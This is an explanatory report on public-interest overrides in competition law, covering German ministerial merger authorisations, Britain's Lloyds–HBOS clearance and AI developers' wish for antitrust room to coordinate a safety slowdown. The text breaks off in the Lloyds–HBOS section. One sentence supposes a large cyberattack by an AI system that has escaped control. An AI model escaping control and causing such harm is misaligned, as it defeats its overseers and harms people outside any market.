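# Public-interest overrides in competition law as models for governing AI risk

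## What is a public-interest override, and why does AI raise the question?

A public-interest override is a statutory power to decide a competition case on grounds other than competition, such as jobs, energy supply, national security or the stability of banks. Germany, Britain and South Africa all have such powers. Decision-makers there have used them to approve deals that harm competition, such as Britain's Lloyds–HBOS bank merger in 2008, and to stop or reshape deals that competition law alone would have allowed. US law has no general power like this. This began to matter to the companies building the most capable AI systems in 2026, because several of their leaders want to slow down together and US antitrust (competition) law may forbid it.

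### What competition law looks at

Competition law rests on the idea that customers do better when firms have to compete for them. Merger control is a competition authority's review of mergers and acquisitions, usually before the companies complete them. The cartel prohibition is the rule against agreements between rivals that restrict competition. In the United States, it is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The European equivalent is Article 101 of the EU treaty (Hua and Belfield, *AI & Antitrust*, 2021). A separate rule against improperly gaining or keeping a monopoly plays little part in what follows.

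Companies normally notify competition authorities of a large merger and wait for a decision, but investigators or injured customers have to find cartels themselves. Penalties for cartels are heavy to make up for this lack of notification. EU fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and Hua and Belfield note that the rules apply to foreign firms with customers in the EU. In the United States, the Department of Justice can prosecute cartels as crimes. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Customers may therefore still sue a company over an agreement the government has approved, unless a statute protects the company.

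In both kinds of case, the authority tries to assess roughly the same harms: higher prices, lower output, worse quality or slower innovation. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, in particular one that would create or strengthen a dominant position, according to the German government's note for the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016). In 2026 the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in the United States, framed the question for the antitrust agencies there as one of consumer welfare, asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation.

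US courts apply two standards to agreements between rivals. They treat naked price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output as illegal per se, which means they presume harm and do not consider justifications. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the damage. Despite its name, this test covers only effects on competition, not whether the agreement was sensible overall.

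Competition authorities usually leave out harm to people outside the market. If two fertiliser makers merge, the authority will want to know whether farmers will pay more. It has no obvious reason to ask about harm to the town downriver of the factory, since the townspeople do not buy fertiliser. Economists call such a harm an externality, and legislatures normally deal with it in a separate statute, such as one on water pollution. A competition authority can consider safety to some extent, because buyers care whether their own car has good brakes, so brakes count as quality. Harm to pedestrians is harder to include because they are not the ones buying the car.

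The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1978. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider that defence. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, one respondent says the case arguably rules out weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefit. The same expert thinks competition agencies lack the competence to make such trade-offs, and fears that a first exception would lead to others for every social and economic cause of the day. This is a serious reason to keep the test narrow. It is also why a country that wants another goal to prevail in some cases tends to write an override into statute, instead of leaving officials to broaden the meaning of "competition".

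### Clearing and blocking

Many countries allow public-interest considerations in competition law, at least for mergers. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016) reports that consumer welfare is central to competition law in every member country, but that the laws of several countries also include public policy objectives. *Accommodating Public Interest Considerations in Domestic Merger Control* (Reader, 2016) finds that competition tests have marginalized other criteria, though many merger regimes still allow them. Some countries, including Mexico, make no explicit exception.

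An override can work in two directions. A clearing override permits a deal or agreement that harms competition. In early 2016 the German economics minister used one to allow EDEKA, a large grocery chain, to buy a smaller one, Kaiser's Tengelmann. The Bundeskartellamt, which may consider only competition, had prohibited the purchase. The minister accepted the harm to competition mainly to safeguard jobs (Competition Policy International, 2016).

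A blocking override stops a deal that competition law alone would allow, or attaches conditions to it. Suppose a buyer from outside the EU wants to acquire a German manufacturer of military equipment. If the buyer sells nothing that competes with the manufacturer's products, the Bundeskartellamt may have no objection. The economics ministry can still restrict the purchase on security grounds. Under the rules Germany described to the OECD in 2016, it could examine any acquisition of 25% or more of the votes. This power comes from Germany's foreign trade law rather than its competition act, but it can still block the deal.

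With a clearing override, the public risks a competitive harm that an authority has already found likely in return for a promised benefit, while a blocking override gives up whatever the deal would have brought to avoid a danger that might never have arisen. Both could apply to AI. Permission for rival developers to slow down together would be a clearing override. A power to stop an acquisition because it would give a careless owner control of a dangerous system would be a blocking override.

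Whether any existing system could carry that weight depends on its details, and six questions bring most of them out:

- Which goals count? Some statutes list the permitted public-interest grounds, and others leave the decision-maker to find them. Under a closed list, AI safety counts only if the legislature adds it or if someone can fit it under an existing heading such as national security.
- Who decides? A minister answers to voters and is also easier to lobby. An authority or tribunal has more distance from both, but a weaker claim to rank jobs against prices.
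- Who advises? An expert opinion matters most when the adviser is independent and publishes it before the decision, so that a minister who departs from it has to explain why.
- What test applies? It makes a great difference whether the benefit must outweigh the harm or merely be relevant, and whether the companies must show that the benefit could not come about in some less harmful way.
- What conditions can the decision-maker attach? A condition is a duty that comes with an approval, such as keeping jobs or selling part of a business. It is worth little if nobody checks on it afterwards.
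- Who can appeal? The right may belong only to the companies, or also to rivals, customers and unions. A court may review the procedure alone or reopen the weighing itself.

### The problem for AI developers

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, should that become necessary. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) supplied the usual name for this. Take two developers, each choosing whether to slow down or press on. If both slow down, both get time to test their systems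 and neither loses ground. If only one does, it loses customers and investors while the danger from the other remains. So each presses on whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with an outcome that neither would have chosen. (If a developer feared the danger more than it valued the lead, it would slow down once it was confident that the other would too, and then trustworthy information might be enough.)

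Much of the evidence that rivalry has this effect is testimony. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024 with the complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and OpenAI's charter, in which the company warns of a race without time for adequate precautions. Executives who call for a joint slowdown may have commercial reasons for wanting one, but people who resign over the matter have fewer such reasons and describe the same pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei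 concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

A coordinated pause is an agreement between AI developers to stop or slow specified work until agreed safety conditions are met, and an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the textbook case of a cartel. Felstead works through a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers are told of the failure and pause similar work, and everyone resumes once safety thresholds are met. If each company does this independently, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a contract to do it, they agree to curtail research and supply, and a court could condemn the contract per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are harder to classify, because one company's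 failed test would still cut another's output, but an independent auditor and objective tests give the companies an argument for the rule of reason. A pause that the law requires breaks no antitrust rule. A clearing override would therefore matter for the contract between companies and for the shared auditor, and AI companies have already asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

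A merger can also end a race, because the merged companies stop competing with each other. Hua and Belfield list mergers among the forms of cooperation that might build trust between developers. OpenAI's charter makes a similar commitment in its "Assist Clause", which says the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that comes close to human-level general AI first. But a merger leaves fewer people in control of a technology that its makers describe as immensely powerful, and one fewer rival to expose or undercut them. The industry is already concentrated. Felstead points to the near-monopolies in advanced chips and in the machines that make them, and to an analysis by the research organisation RAND that found features of a natural monopoly in the market for the underlying AI models.

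### The case for leaving competition alone

Some people think competition is itself the safeguard. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to any company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a competitive market allows for both responsibility and progress.

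The fullest account of how that might work comes from Amodei (2026), who is himself among those wanting to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

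Rivalry also keeps a few companies from setting the pace for everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is currently winning, and the leader has the most to gain from preserving the current ranking. Another respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

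The worry about collusion seems well founded, but the claim that the market will supply enough safety is weaker. Companies compete on the kinds of safety that customers and recruits can see and care about, whereas much of the harm from a large cyberattack by an AI system that had escaped control would fall on people who aren't customers. Amodei, who has good reason to speak well of the Race to the Top, calls the race to the bottom "very real" and now wants speed limits in legislation. This doesn't show that the companies should choose the limits themselves.

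### Mergers and agreements

Legislators built the German, British and South African systems mainly for mergers, but AI companies mostly want agreements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes how OpenAI, following a similar statement from Anthropic, called in June 2026 for an international organisation that could make coordinated slowing possible. OpenAI was seeking room to act alongside its rivals rather than to acquire them.

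A merger override is poorly suited to approving a pause. A merger usually comes before the authority as a settled contract between named companies, and the decision-maker approves or rejects it once, perhaps with conditions. A pause might last for months. Its triggers would depend on future test results, new developers might need to join halfway through, and somebody would have to decide when it ends. A merger is also much harder to undo. Yet in a country whose only override covers mergers, two AI developers could ask a minister for permission to merge permanently, but not to pause work together for six months.

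## How does Germany let a minister permit a prohibited merger, and has it worked?

German economics ministers permitted ten prohibited mergers between 1974 and 2019 under section 42 of the competition act (GWB). This power, called ministerial authorisation, is a clearing override and covers only mergers, since parliament has repealed a companion power that let the minister exempt cartels. The procedure is unusually open and has kept the Bundeskartellamt out of politics fairly well. But most of the promised benefits never arrived or did not depend on the merger, according to Budzinski and Stöhr in *Der Ministererlaubnis-Fall Miba/Zollern*, which draws on an analysis of the first 22 cases.

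### From prohibition to decision

Parliament created the power in 1973, together with merger control itself. The Bundeskartellamt decides first. If it prohibits a merger, the companies can appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, apply to the economics minister, or do both at once. (The European Commission reviews deals large enough to fall under EU merger rules, which takes many of the biggest ones out of the minister's reach.)

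Only the companies can start the second stage. They must apply in writing within one month of the prohibition or, if they challenge it in court, within one month of the day the prohibition becomes final. If they withdraw the application, the minister can no longer authorise the merger. By this stage the Bundeskartellamt has usually spent at least four months on the case and has published its decision, so anyone can read what harm the companies want the minister to accept.

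Next the minister must obtain an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, an independent expert body that advises the government on competition policy. The Commission examines the benefits the companies claim, weighs them against the harm and publishes its view. The minister may disagree, but since 2017 has had to justify any departure separately in the decision. The governments of the federal states where the companies have their seats can also comment.

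The ministry then holds a public hearing, unless all the parties agree to waive it. The parties can include competitors, suppliers, customers and employee associations, if the ministry accepts that the decision would substantially affect them. More than 30 parties joined the proceedings over the E.ON/Ruhrgas energy merger, according to the German government's note for the OECD. The Monopolies Commission can explain its opinion at the hearing, and the ministry can exclude the public to protect trade secrets.

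The minister is supposed to decide within four months. At the time of the OECD note, missing that deadline did not count as a procedural error. Since 2017 the ministry has had to explain a delay to parliament, and an application counts as refused after six months unless the companies request and get an extension.

The law requires the minister to make the decision personally and not to appear biased. In 2002 and 2006 the ministry's state secretary, its most senior official, decided instead because of the ministers' conflicts of interest. One minister had worked in the industry concerned, and the other had commented publicly on the case and had personal ties to one of the companies.

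### What the companies have to show

The minister must authorise the merger if it meets either of two tests: its benefits to the economy as a whole outweigh the restraint of competition, or an overriding public interest justifies it. The first test is loosely tied to a 1967 law. *Die Ministererlaubnis im Rahmen der kartellrechtlichen Fusionskontrolle* (2015), a briefing by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, explains that a merger benefits the whole economy if it advances the aims of state economic policy. The 1967 law names several such aims: stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth. Most applicants have relied on this test. The second test is looser still, and the ministry treats the grounds under both as "common welfare considerations".

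The GWB does not list permitted grounds, and the minister can recognise new ones. Past applicants have cited energy supply, medical care, technical know-how, research, the rescue of important companies and the diversity of the press. The minister must also consider how well the merging companies can compete in markets abroad, which gives some legal basis to the argument that Germany needs national champions.

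The German government told the OECD that a public-interest ground counts only if, in each case, the merger causes the benefit, the benefit is of great significance, the companies support it with concrete evidence, and no other way to achieve it would do less harm to competition. If a struggling manufacturer has valuable know-how, for example, a dominant rival's promise to preserve it isn't enough when a smaller buyer would preserve it too. These requirements are sensible, and most of the later argument about section 42 is over whether ministers have taken them seriously.

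The minister also cannot permit a merger, however large its benefit, if the restraint of competition would endanger the market economy as a system. This might stop a minister from letting one company take over a whole sector, but it leaves wide discretion over less extreme mergers.

If the Bundeskartellamt has found that a merger will harm competition, for example because shoppers in a district will lose their main alternative supermarket, the minister has to start from that finding unless it is obviously implausible, speculative or contradictory, or new facts have come up. The minister may, however, give the harm a different weight. The law gives the minister no discretion to refuse permission once a test for granting it is met, but this matters little in practice because the minister has a wide margin of judgement over whether it is met. Each decision must concern an individual merger,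 so the minister cannot approve a category of mergers in advance.

The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, but they may not subject the companies' conduct to continuous supervision. This rule is meant to stop merger control from turning into government management of an industry. A duty to sell a subsidiary fits the rule easily because the company does it once, but a duty to keep people employed for five years fits less well because someone has to keep checking compliance. The promises that ministers have found most attractive, jobs and investment, also require this continued checking.

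Appeals go to the Düsseldorf court, which may not review the minister's assessment of the state and development of the economy. This limit is meant to keep political judgements from becoming legal ones. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages concluded in May 2015 that it put both tests beyond judicial review and left the court to review mainly procedural errors. The court was more willing to intervene when it heard the EDEKA case a year later.

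### Ten authorisations

These are the authorisations up to the end of 2019, with the main grounds:

| Year | Merger | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | VEBA/Gelsenberg | Oil supply |
| 1976 | Babcock/Artos | Jobs |
| 1977 | Thyssen/Hüller (partial) | Technical know-how |
| 1979 | VEBA/BP | Energy supply |
| 1981 | IBH/Wibau | Access to foreign markets |
| 1989 | Daimler-Benz/MBB | International competitiveness, lower subsidies |
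| 2002 | E.ON/Ruhrgas | Energy supply, international competitiveness |
| 2008 | Greifswald university hospital/Wolgast hospital | Medical research and teaching |
| 2016 | EDEKA/Kaiser's Tengelmann | Jobs, workers' rights |
| 2019 | Miba/Zollern | Know-how and innovation for the energy transition |

*German federal minister overrides the prohibition of a slide bearing business*, a law-firm article from August 2019, gives the same total and adds that most of the ten came with far-reaching conditions.

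By June 2016, the German government had reported 22 applications to the OECD. Ministers had granted nine and refused six, and the companies had withdrawn the other seven after the Monopolies Commission opposed them. Miba/Zollern was the 23rd, and its approval brought the totals to ten granted, six refused and seven withdrawn by the end of 2019. The Bundeskartellamt reviewed some 45,000 mergers over the period to 2016 and prohibited about 200.

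Few companies apply, but ministers approved ten of the 16 cases they decided, a reasonable success rate for mergers that the competition authority had already found harmful. The government nevertheless presents these figures as proof that an authorisation is very hard to get. The success rate is partly due to selection, since companies with a weak case presumably don't apply, or give up when they see the Commission's opinion. A respectable ground doesn't guarantee success either. In 1997 the minister refused the takeover of the German potash producer Kali + Salz by its Canadian rival PCS, although the ministry had considered the need to merge in order to survive on world markets.

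The seven withdrawals suggest that the Commission's advice influences applicants. It has had less influence on ministers who wanted a deal. In E.ON/Ruhrgas, EDEKA/Kaiser's Tengelmann and Miba/Zollern, the ministry granted authorisation against the Commission's advice. In Daimler-Benz/MBB, which combined the carmaker with an aerospace group, a majority of the Commission backed authorisation with conditions, and the chairman, Ulrich Immenga, resigned over the case.

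### E.ON/Ruhrgas and the security of gas supply

E.ON, one of Germany's largest electricity companies, wanted control of Ruhrgas, the country's largest gas importer. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited the purchase in early 2002. E.ON held stakes in many local utilities, which bought gas wholesale. A merged group could have steered their orders to Ruhrgas and kept rival suppliers out.

E.ON argued that the merger would improve Germany's energy security. Germany bought most of its gas from a few foreign producers under long contracts. E.ON said its money would allow Ruhrgas to invest in gas fields and pipelines abroad and bargain with the producers on more equal terms. The Monopolies Commission was not persuaded that Ruhrgas needed a merger to do this.

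The minister, Werner Müller, had been a manager at VEBA, one of the companies that formed E.ON, so his state secretary, Alfred Tacke, made the decision. Tacke authorised the merger in July 2002, on condition that E.ON sell several holdings and auction some of its gas to competitors. Rivals appealed, and the Düsseldorf court suspended the authorisation because of procedural errors, including Tacke's absence from the hearing. The ministry held a second hearing and issued a revised authorisation with stricter conditions in September, but the court kept the merger on hold. In January 2003, before the judges could rule on the merits, E.ON settled with the companies that had appealed. They withdrew their appeals, and the merger went ahead.

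Gas kept flowing for almost two decades after the merger, but this is weak evidence that the merger made Germany's supply more secure, because Ruhrgas had supplied the country reliably for decades before E.ON owned it. By 2021 Russia was providing more than half of Germany's gas imports, and E.ON had spun off the old Ruhrgas business as part of a new company, Uniper. When Russia cut its deliveries in 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at prices that would have bankrupted it, and the German state took it over.

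It would be unfair to blame all this on the 2002 decision. Successive governments had welcomed Russian gas and the pipelines that carried it, and a separate Ruhrgas might have signed much the same contracts. But this also counts against the original argument for the merger, because if supply depended mainly on where the gas came from and on foreign policy, it did not depend much on who owned the importer. Budzinski and Stöhr found that, in general, the benefits mostly failed to appear or did not need the merger. That finding fits this case well, especially the second part.

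### EDEKA/Kaiser's Tengelmann and the job guarantee

Kaiser's Tengelmann was a loss-making supermarket chain with roughly 450 shops and 16,000 employees, strongest in Berlin, Munich and parts of North Rhine-Westphalia. Its owner wanted to sell the whole chain to EDEKA, Germany's largest grocer. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited the sale on 1 April 2015 because it would have considerably worsened competition in many regional markets and city districts that were already highly concentrated. The two companies applied for an authorisation four weeks later, the first such application from the food trade.

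In August 2015 the Monopolies Commission advised the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, against authorisation because it was not convinced that the takeover would save jobs on balance. When a supermarket closes, its customers shop at others, which then need staff. A buyer with shops nearby also has reason to cut duplicate jobs. Gabriel authorised the takeover in March 2016, more than ten months after the application, and the Commission's chairman, Daniel Zimmer, resigned in protest.

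The conditions were tough, and more specific and enforceable than the assurances companies usually give about employment. EDEKA had to conclude collective agreements with the unions before completing the purchase, and to protect the jobs of the chain's employees for five years. For several years it also could not freely hand the shops over to the independent merchants who run many EDEKA stores and who less often have collective agreements or works councils.

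Three competitors, Rewe, Markant and Norma, appealed, and in July 2016 the Düsseldorf court suspended the authorisation in an interim ruling. The judges saw grounds to suspect Gabriel of bias because he had held talks with the heads of EDEKA and Tengelmann in December 2015, during the proceedings. The ministry had kept no proper record of the talks in the file, and Gabriel had not included Rewe, which had made its own offer for the chain. Gabriel rejected the accusation and disputed the court's account of the meetings.

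The court also criticised the substance of the decision. It did not accept that preserving collective agreements and works councils could count as an overriding public interest. Saving jobs could count, but Gabriel had not established the necessary facts, because his conditions protected jobs in the Kaiser's Tengelmann shops but left EDEKA free to cut jobs elsewhere in the group. The judges could not second-guess the minister's view of the economy, but their review went well beyond procedure, covering which interests the law recognises and whether he had considered potential job losses as well as the jobs saved.

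The court never ruled in the main proceedings. The other two competitors had already withdrawn their appeals, and Rewe dropped its own after mediation by the former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, when it agreed to take about 60 of the Berlin shops. EDEKA took most of the rest around the turn of the year, and the Kaiser's Tengelmann name disappeared over the following months.

The guarantee was valuable to shop staff because collective agreements protected them whichever company became their employer. But to judge whether the authorisation saved jobs in Germany, one would need to know how many posts EDEKA shed elsewhere and how many of the shops other grocers would have bought, as well as the number of protected posts. Well-placed supermarkets in Berlin and Munich would have attracted some other buyers. The settlement with Rewe showed this, since about 60 shops went to another buyer and no longer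 depended on EDEKA to survive.

### Miba/Zollern and the promise to invest

The third contested case was much smaller. Miba, an Austrian company, and Zollern, a German one, wanted to combine their plain bearing businesses. Plain bearings support a rotating shaft on a thin film of oil, without balls or rollers, in large engines and wind turbine gearboxes. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited the joint venture in January 2019. The Monopolies Commission advised against an authorisation, but the minister, Peter Altmaier, granted one on 19 August.

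According to Gleiss Lutz, a law firm that acted in the case, Altmaier permitted the joint venture on the grounds that it would protect know-how and potential for innovation that Germany needed for the energy transition and sustainability. To secure this, he required the companies to invest at least €50 million over five years. In a list of questions to the government, members of parliament from the liberal FDP noted that he had justified the exception partly by environmental goals. The government answered the questions in *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern*.

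An investment condition is useful because an auditor can check whether the companies have spent the money, but it is a weak measure of everything else. Competition might have led the companies to invest a similar sum without the merger. Spending in a German plant also doesn't show that the know-how would otherwise have been lost, or that it was used to make better wind turbines. The environmental goals depend on even more steps. The merger has to improve the bearings, the bearings have to improve the turbines, and the better turbines have to cut emissions by more than separate research by two competing firms would have done.

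Budzinski and Stöhr argued that the results of earlier applications were reason to be especially sceptical of this one. In their subtitle, they ask whether Germany was choosing European champions over competition. The worry is reasonable here because a minister can describe almost any engineering merger as a defence of know-how, and innovation seems to affect some public goal in almost every industry.

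### How far the evidence on benefits goes

Budzinski and Stöhr's finding covers all 22 cases before Miba/Zollern, including those in which ministers refused or the companies withdrew. Those failed applications can show that a merger was unnecessary, for example if a company said it needed one to preserve its research and the research survived without it. But the finding combines cases in which the benefit did not come about with cases in which it did but the merger was not instrumental in it. Judgements of the second kind depend on what would have happened otherwise, and over twenty or thirty years people can reasonably disagree about that. The sample is also small, and ministers granted only nine of the 22 applications.

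Even so, a much better record would be surprising, given how a minister has to decide. An authority with no stake in the outcome has already investigated the harm. The benefit is a forecast, and much of the evidence for it comes from companies that want the deal. Section 42 doesn't require anyone to compare the forecast with the result later. The ministry can enforce conditions, but a company may meet all of them while the public gets little from the merger. EDEKA could have protected the job of every shop assistant it took over and still have employed fewer people in total.

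### Who may challenge the minister

Competitors exposed the procedural faults in both E.ON/Ruhrgas and EDEKA/Kaiser's Tengelmann. At that time, a third party could appeal if the ministry had admitted it to the proceedings and the authorisation affected its economic interests. Parliament changed the rule in 2017, a year after the EDEKA ruling. A third party must now show that the authorisation infringes its individual rights, as the law firm Oppenhoff (2026) explains.

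This difference decides most cases. A supermarket chain may well lose customers when its largest competitor grows even larger, which gives it an economic interest in the merger. Showing that the minister violated one of the chain's own rights is much harder, because the GWB protects competition for everyone's benefit and doesn't guarantee any company's market share. Under the 2017 rule, Rewe might not have got a hearing. The merging companies can still appeal if the minister refuses them, so the change made authorisations easier to defend in court than refusals.

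The government now wants to reverse this. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026) would delete the sentence added in 2017, so that an effect on a third party's economic interests would again be enough. The ministry released a draft in June 2026 and the government published its own version on 15 July, according to CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition*. The chancellor sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 14 August.

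In the explanatory memorandum, the government says that the 2017 restriction went too far. It reasons that effective court review seems necessary because an authorisation is an exception that permits a merger the Bundeskartellamt has expressly found harmful. It sees all the more need for review because companies seldom ask for an authorisation and the effects on the market concerned are mostly large. It also cites the critical public discussion of these cases and their need for transparency.

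The bill would also change such an appeal in other ways. The Düsseldorf court could add parties to a case itself, whereas it now depends on whom the ministry has admitted. Parties could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice without first obtaining leave, so Germany's highest civil court might finally give some guidance on section 42. But the ministry could refuse to disclose documents from its file that it considers unnecessary for the parties' case, though the court would decide if they objected. That clause matters because part of the problem in EDEKA was that the file had no record of certain meetings. BRAK (2026), the federal chamber of lawyers, supports the bill's general aims but fears that some provisions would noticeably weaken the legal position of companies and third parties.

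The bill is now before the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament. The Greens have put forward their own motion on the reform, the Bundestag reported on 7 October (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026, *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht*). A week later, experts at a committee hearing disagreed about the bill as a whole (Jeglinski, 2026, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*).

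Wider appeal rights have a drawback that the government's memorandum omits. Competitors appeal for their own reasons and stop when it suits them. E.ON settled with its opponents, and Rewe gave up its appeal in a deal that brought it shops. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the authorisation was lawful. But since 2017 hardly anyone outside the merging companies has been able to go to court, which seems worse. Consumer associations that receive public money can join the proceedings when a merger affects many consumers, and they would be harder to buy off with a commercial deal.

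### Keep the power or abolish it?

The best argument for ministerial authorisation is that it helps protect the Bundeskartellamt's independence, which was one purpose of the 1973 design. A company with friends in government has little reason to pressure an official who may consider only competition when it can take its case to a minister afterwards. The E.ON, EDEKA and Miba cases all show this working. In each, the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the merger and published its reasons, and the minister could not rewrite its findings. Without this ministerial power, some of the same political pressure would probably fall on the authority, where it would be harder to see.

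Defenders also argue that the minister can be held responsible, because everyone knows who took the decision, and the application, the Commission's opinion and the outcome are all public. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe the instrument as a general political correction, which suits a minister who answers to voters. But few voters choose a party because of a supermarket merger, and the public learned how Gabriel had conducted the EDEKA case largely because competitors went to court.

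The people who would abolish the power have the stronger evidence on results. A single decision-maker with no fixed list of grounds is an obvious target for lobbying, and a company with thousands of employees can get a meeting that its customers can't. The benefits go to identifiable people, such as the staff of a failing chain, while each shopper bears a small share of the harm and may never notice it. Given these pressures and forecasts that nobody has to check, it is not surprising that ministers have sometimes overruled the experts they were legally required to consult.

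Abolishing ministerial authorisation would prevent bad authorisations but put the independence of the Bundeskartellamt, the part of the system with the best record, at greater risk. Parliament could make a less drastic reform by requiring the minister to state in each authorisation what benefit the merger is forecast to bring, by when, and how to tell whether the merger caused it. The Monopolies Commission, which already covers past cases in its biennial reports, could then review each authorisation after five years and publish its findings.

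## How did Britain clear a bank merger to protect financial stability?

Peter Mandelson, the British business secretary, cleared Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS on 31 October 2008, six weeks after the two banks announced it. The competition authority had found enough risk to customers to justify an in-depth investigation. Mandelson decided against one because he thought the benefit to financial stability outweighed that risk. Financial stability was not a permitted ground for such a decision when the banks announced the deal, so the government added it to the statute while the case was under way. HBOS did not collapse, but the state still had to invest about £20 billion in the merged bank, and that money may have done more than the merger to save HBOS.

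### How the Enterprise Act works

In earlier decades, British ministers often decided large merger cases on political as well as legal grounds (Forrester and Mahoney, *Exceptional Approval of Major Mergers*, 2009). The *Enterprise Act 2002* gave most of these decisions to independent authorities that apply a competition test, but kept a role for ministers in a few public-interest cases. In 2008, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) reviewed mergers first and could refer them to the Competition Commission for an in-depth inquiry. The Competition and Markets Authority has since taken over both roles.

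A public-interest case begins when the minister gives the authority an intervention notice, which brings a public-interest ground into the review. The notice must name the merger and the ground. The minister must give it before the authority decides whether to refer the merger, and can give only one notice for each merger.

The authority then reports by a date the minister sets. It decides whether the merger may be expected to lessen competition substantially, and summarises what others have told it about the public-interest ground. It can also give its own advice on that ground. In media cases the communications regulator, Ofcom, writes a second report.

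The minister must accept the authority's competition findings. Under the Act, any loss of competition counts as contrary to the public interest unless a relevant ground justifies it. The minister may weigh only the competition findings and the grounds in the notice, so jobs at a bank's head office, for instance, can't count in a case about financial stability. If the minister refers the merger for an in-depth inquiry, the minister makes the final decision afterwards. If not, the merger can go ahead, with or without undertakings (binding promises from the companies, such as to sell part of the business).

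Any "person aggrieved" by the decision has four weeks to apply to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The Tribunal reviews whether the decision was lawful and cannot replace it with one it thinks better.

The German minister acts only after a merger has been prohibited, whereas a British minister intervenes at the start and can prevent a full investigation of the merger's harm by declining to refer it. Britain also has no equivalent of Germany's Monopolies Commission, so no independent body has to examine the claimed benefits before the minister clears a deal.

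### The permitted grounds

Section 58 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lists the grounds. Those in force in 2026 are:

- **News:** accurate presentation of news, free expression of opinion and a sufficient plurality of views in newspapers and news programmes.
- **Media ownership and broadcasting:** enough different owners of the media serving each audience, a wide range of high-quality broadcasting, and owners with a genuine commitment to broadcasting standards.
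- **Financial stability:** maintaining the stability of the UK financial system.
- **Public health emergencies:** maintaining the capability in the United Kingdom to combat them and mitigate their effects.

National security was on the list of public-interest considerations in section 58 of the Enterprise Act 2002 until a separate law began to cover those cases. Hansard's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Amendment of Section 58 Considerations) Order 2025* (2025) records that in July 2025 the government asked the House of Lords to approve further changes to section 58.

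The list of grounds is closed, but a minister can add to it by making an order, which both Houses of Parliament must approve within 28 days. The order can apply to mergers already under review. A minister can also give an intervention notice on a ground that isn't yet in the Act, provided the minister states in the notice when Parliament will consider it.

The government used this power again during the COVID-19 pandemic, adding a ground that allowed it to block takeovers of companies needed in a health emergency or impose conditions on them, according to Browne Jacobson's *Acquisitions of businesses critical to health emergencies to be subject to control*. According to TSO's *The Enterprise Act 2002 (Specification of Additional Section 58 Consideration) Order 2020* (2020), the minister made the order and laid it before Parliament on 22 June 2020, and it took effect the next day. Parliament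 could vote on it later. AI safety isn't one of the grounds for intervention, but a minister with a majority in both Houses could add it just as fast.

### The takeover and the new ground

Lloyds TSB had wanted to grow by merger for years. In 2001 the government blocked its bid for another bank, Abbey National, on the Competition Commission's advice. Lloyds and HBOS considered merging in 2006 but dropped the idea because of competition law, according to Forrester and Mahoney.

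By September 2008 HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender, was in serious trouble. It relied heavily on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial institutions and investors instead of depositors, and that funding was becoming hard to get. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and Lloyds and HBOS announced their merger on 18 September.

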